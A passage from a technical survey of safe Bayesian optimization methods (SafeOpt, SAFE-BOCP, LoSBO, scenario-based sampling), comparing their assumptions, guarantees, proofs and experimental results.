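In the main simulation, Zhang and colleagues used a function of one variable with norm 1.69 and exact measurements. Without noise, SafeOpt needs only β = B, so it ran with a constant of 1.69. When the GP had the right kernel, SafeOpt had no violations, as the theorem guarantees. When the GP's lengthscale was three times too long, SafeOpt's share of unsafe trials was above 30 percent for a considerable part of the 50-round run. With the same wrong lengthscale and α = 0.3, SAFE-BOCP's share stayed below 30 percent throughout. SAFE-BOCP also found a better setting, reaching 97.5 percent of the optimum compared with 94.5 percent for SafeOpt.

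That comparison tests SafeOpt under conditions its theorem excludes. With the right kernel, a sufficient norm bound and 20 rounds, SafeOpt reached about 83 percent of the optimum without a violation, while SAFE-BOCP, which was allowed two violations, reached 84.5 percent. A user who trusts the kernel and the norm bound gains very little from allowing those violations.

The other tests used problems whose norm is unknown. In one, the algorithm recommended 100 films to each of ten users, and a recommendation counted as unsafe if the user had rated the film below 4 out of 5. SafeOpt with a guessed B of 3 recommended some unsafe films, while SAFE-BOCP kept the share of unsafe recommendations within each α tested. In a simulated chemical reactor with noisy measurements, SafeOpt with the same guess met the safety target only when the noise was strong enough to make its β large, while SAFE-BOCP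 met its target at every noise level.

### Safety relative to a treatment that nobody received

SAFE-BOCP requires observing each violation, which is impossible in some applications. For example, a clinical trial may require a new drug to be no worse than the standard one, but we can't observe how the standard drug would have worked in a patient who took the new one. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) extends the method to such comparisons.

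The method starts with earlier data on the standard treatment and trains a predictor on one part of it. On the other part, it measures how far the real outcomes exceeded the predictions, and adds a high quantile of these errors to each new prediction. The standard treatment's outcome exceeds the resulting upper limit with probability at most ε. A trial counts as unsafe if the new treatment's outcome falls short of this limit by more than a chosen tolerance. SAFE-BOCP then adjusts β as before.

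Some violations go unnoticed because the limit was too low, so the algorithm has to aim for a smaller share of visible violations, α′ = (α − ε)/(1 − ε). For α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, α′ is about 0.04. With four estimated quantities at the same ε, α′ falls to about 0.01. Since SAFE-BOCP must allow more than one violation per run, the study would then need about 100 trials before the guarantee could apply.

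In tests on film ratings and the simulated reactor, the violations that the algorithm noticed stayed below the allowed rate, and few of them were real. The theorem is less convincing. It states that each trial is safe with probability at least 1 − α, but its proof relies on the guarantee of Zhang and colleagues, which limits only the share of violations over a whole run. A patient treated after a long safe stretch, when β is 0, may face a much higher risk than α. Avery and colleagues themselves write that controlling the violation rate is not enough for most high-risk applications, including medical ones.

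### A safe set without β

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, rules out violations altogether under two assumptions. Fiedler and colleagues require a Lipschitz constant L for the function and a limit E on the size of the noise. After each trial, the safe set grows by the rule

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ ∪ {x : yₜ₋₁ − E − L·d(xₜ₋₁, x) ≥ h}.

For example, with h = 0, L = 2 and E = 0.1, a measurement of 0.9 at one input admits every input within 0.4 of it. The rule does not use the GP.

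The proof takes one line. Suppose that x joins the set after a trial at x′ that returned y = f(x′) + ε. Then

f(x) ≥ f(x′) − L·d(x′, x) = y − ε − L·d(x′, x) ≥ y − E − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h.

The first step uses the Lipschitz constant, the next uses the noise limit, and the last is the condition for joining the set. Since the seeds are safe, every later member is safe too. The argument has no failure probability and holds for any β, any kernel and any way of picking inputs from the set.

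LoSBO still uses μ ± βσ to choose among the safe inputs, but a poor β affects only the search. SafeOpt forbids a tuning phase, whereas a LoSBO user can change β in the middle of a run, or re-estimate the lengthscale from the data, without any risk to the machine.

Normal noise has no upper limit, but the proof needs only ε ≤ E in every round, and a user can choose an E large enough to make that highly probable. For 50 rounds, setting E to 3.5 noise standard deviations makes the probability 99 percent, and the safety guarantee then holds with the same probability.

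### How LoSBO performed

Fiedler and colleagues also ran LoSBO with β = 2 in their SafeOpt benchmark on functions of norm 10. None of LoSBO's runs violated the constraint and only 0.018 percent never got started, while almost 4 percent of SafeOpt's runs with the same constant violated the constraint. LoSBO's final choice scored 90.9 percent on average, about two percentage points above SafeOpt with β = 2 and more than eight above SafeOpt with the correct norm bound.

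This result explains why a constant of 2 can look so good in practice. It is far too small for valid intervals on these functions, but it makes the search optimistic, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that this optimism improves performance. In SafeOpt, the same optimism also determines which inputs are treated as safe.

The tests suited LoSBO in several ways. The functions had one variable, and the experimenters had computed the Lipschitz constant from the function itself. The noise never exceeded 0.01. Each run began in the safe interval that contained the function's maximum, at a point where the function's value was at least E above the threshold.

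Stronger noise would hurt LoSBO more than SafeOpt, because LoSBO's safe-set rule uses each measurement separately instead of averaging them. Fiedler and colleagues set E to twice the noise limit in these tests, so that safe inputs would not produce readings below the threshold. With this setting, a seed less than one noise limit above the threshold can never add a new input to the safe set, however often it is measured, whereas SafeOpt's lower bound at the seed would keep rising with every repeat.

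LoSBO also lacks SafeOpt's guarantee of eventually finding the best input it can safely reach. The proof of that guarantee relies on using the GP's intervals to expand the safe set, which LoSBO does not do. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that there are pathological cases in which LoSBO fails to explore, although they have not seen one. A GP whose intervals are wrong and too narrow could produce such a case. If the upper bound at a safe input is far too low, the algorithm marks the input as neither an expander nor a maximizer and may never test it. Raising β fixes this, but the user has to notice the problem first.

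In more than about three dimensions, a grid of inputs becomes too large for either algorithm. LoSBO's safe set is a collection of balls around the tested inputs, so an optimizer can search each ball without a grid. Fiedler and colleagues use this in a variant called LoS-GP-UCB, which drops the expanders and has the same safety guarantee.

### The Lipschitz constant is also a guess

One objection to LoSBO is that it replaces one unknown number with another. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* makes this point, describing the Lipschitz constant L as more interpretable than a norm but typically just as unknown. Methods exist for estimating L from data, but they need function values from the region of interest, which would have to be collected safely before L is known.

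A wrong L is as dangerous as a wrong B. If the true slope in the earlier example reaches 3 instead of 2, an input at distance 0.4 can have a value as low as −0.4 and still join the safe set. The proof then no longer guarantees safety, because its first step is false.

Replacing the norm bound with a slope limit is still worthwhile. A slope limit describes how the machine behaves, such as how much the tracking error can change when a gain changes by 0.01, and control engineers have worked with such limits for decades. It is also the weaker assumption for the squared exponential kernel, where a norm bound implies a slope limit but not vice versa.

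The more serious difficulty is that L must hold across the whole domain, including places the algorithm should never visit. A controller's performance may change gently across the useful range but collapse within a narrow band where the system becomes unstable. The slope in that band then determines L, and doubling L halves the distance the algorithm can move after each trial. If performance jumps, no L is correct. Fiedler and colleagues note that the rule can use any known limit on how fast f falls with distance, provided the limit shrinks to zero at zero distance, which again excludes jumps.

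### Limits from sampled noise

Scenario methods set limits on uncertainty by simulation instead of a formula. They draw many samples from an assumed distribution and use the most extreme ones as the limits. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) apply this to measurement noise in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*.

Suppose the computer draws 459 noise values and takes the largest absolute value as the limit. If real noise exceeded that limit with a probability above 1 percent, the chance that all 459 draws had stayed within it would be at most 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or just under 1 percent. The computer's draws therefore have at least a 99 percent chance of producing a limit that a new noise value stays within with a probability of at least 99 percent.

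Raising the confidence from 99 to 99.99 percent only doubles the number of draws, to 917, while raising the probability to 99.99 percent multiplies the number by about a hundred. Tokmak and colleagues raise the confidence level each round so that the guarantee covers a run of any length.

They then combine the limits from all rounds into a multiplier,

βₜ = ‖f‖ + √(s/λ) · √(ε̄₁² + … + ε̄ₜ²),

where ε̄ᵢ is the sampled limit for round i and s is a number below 1 that depends on the inputs. The method still requires the norm of f, so it replaces the noise constant R and leaves the harder assumption in place. What it adds is flexibility. The noise may have heavy tails, as network delays do, or depend on the input, as long as the user can simulate it.

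For ordinary noise, the resulting multiplier β is large. With B = 2, λ = 1 and normal noise of standard deviation 0.5, each limit is about 1.7, and after 50 trials β is about 14, compared with 4.45 from the log-determinant formula for random inputs. β grows like the square root of the number of trials because it allows for every noise value being as bad as the worst one sampled.

The proof also has a gap. Each limit holds with probability 1 − ν in its own round, where ν is the chance of failure the user accepts, but Tokmak and colleagues use the same 1 − ν for the whole noise history. At ν = 0.01, the chance that all of 50 independent noise values respect their limits may be as low as 61 percent. This hardly matters with normal noise, because the formula only requires the sum of squares to be large enough, but with heavy tails a single outlier can dominate that sum. Dividing ν by the number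 of rounds would close the gap. For 50 rounds, this takes roughly 65,000 draws in the last round, which a computer can produce in an instant.

### Limits from sampled functions

The 2026 paper on function-based uncertainty quantification goes further and samples the unknown function. It writes f as a sum of fixed basis functions with random coefficients. In each round, the computer draws coefficients and noise values, subtracts the noise from the real measurements, and shifts the coefficients by the smallest amount that makes the function pass through the resulting values. After many repetitions, the lowest sampled value at each input becomes the lower bound and the highest becomes the upper bound. The method uses no multiplier β, norm or Lipschitz constant. With suitable basis functions, the samples can contain jumps.

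The result is the per-round guarantee described earlier, with probability 1 − ν at confidence 1 − κ, where κ again accounts for the chance that the computer draws unrepresentative samples. The bounds must hold at all inputs at once, so the required number of samples grows with the size of the grid. For a single function on 1,000 inputs, with ν and κ both at 1 percent, the theorem requires roughly 210,000 sampled functions in each round. A second version of the method can give tighter bounds by counting the samples that determine them.

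All of this depends on the assumption that the true function is drawn from the same distribution as the samples. There is no guarantee for a machine whose behaviour is untypical of that distribution, just as a constant β justified by the GP model gives no guarantee for an untypical function. The user can choose heavier tails or rougher basis functions as a precaution, but cannot test that choice before the first trial.

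The distribution of the samples after the data arrive is a further assumption. Take a single input with a standard normal prior and standard normal noise, and a measurement of 2. The sampled values then average 2, whereas GP regression gives a mean of 1 because it allows for noise having raised the measurement. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* acknowledges that its samples generally do not follow the Bayesian posterior and treats their distribution as part of the model. The difference matters for a safe algorithm because measurements raised by noise are the ones that lead it to accept unsafe inputs. The wide bounds from many samples offset some of this optimism.

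On hardware, the method tuned a Furuta pendulum for 20 iterations without a violation, which counts as a single successful run.

### Three promises and the harm they allow

| Method | What the user must know | Promise | Harm allowed while learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-BOCP | Safe seeds, and whether each trial was unsafe | At most a share α of the T trials is unsafe | Up to αT violations, and never fewer than one |
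| LoSBO | Lipschitz constant and noise limit | No trial is unsafe | None |
| Sampled noise | Norm of f and a simulator for the noise | Valid intervals with probability 1 − ν, at confidence 1 − κ | A small chance of violations |
| Sampled functions | A distribution that includes the true function as a typical draw | In each round, a safe trial with probability 1 − ν, at confidence 1 − κ | A small chance of a violation in every round |

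SAFE-BOCP assumes the least and allows the most harm. It also counts all violations equally, so a trial just below the threshold uses as much of the allowance as a crash. That is acceptable for film recommendations, or for a robot that can get up after a fall. But if the first violation destroys the machine, the run ends before the remaining rounds in which β would have been infinite.

LoSBO gives the right kind of guarantee for such a machine, provided that someone can justify a value of L. Sampled functions are an alternative where performance may jump, but the chances of failure add up over the rounds. To keep the total chance of failure over 50 rounds below 1 percent on a grid of 1,000 inputs, the user would have to set both ν and κ to about 0.01 percent, and the theorem would then require about 22 million sampled functions per round.
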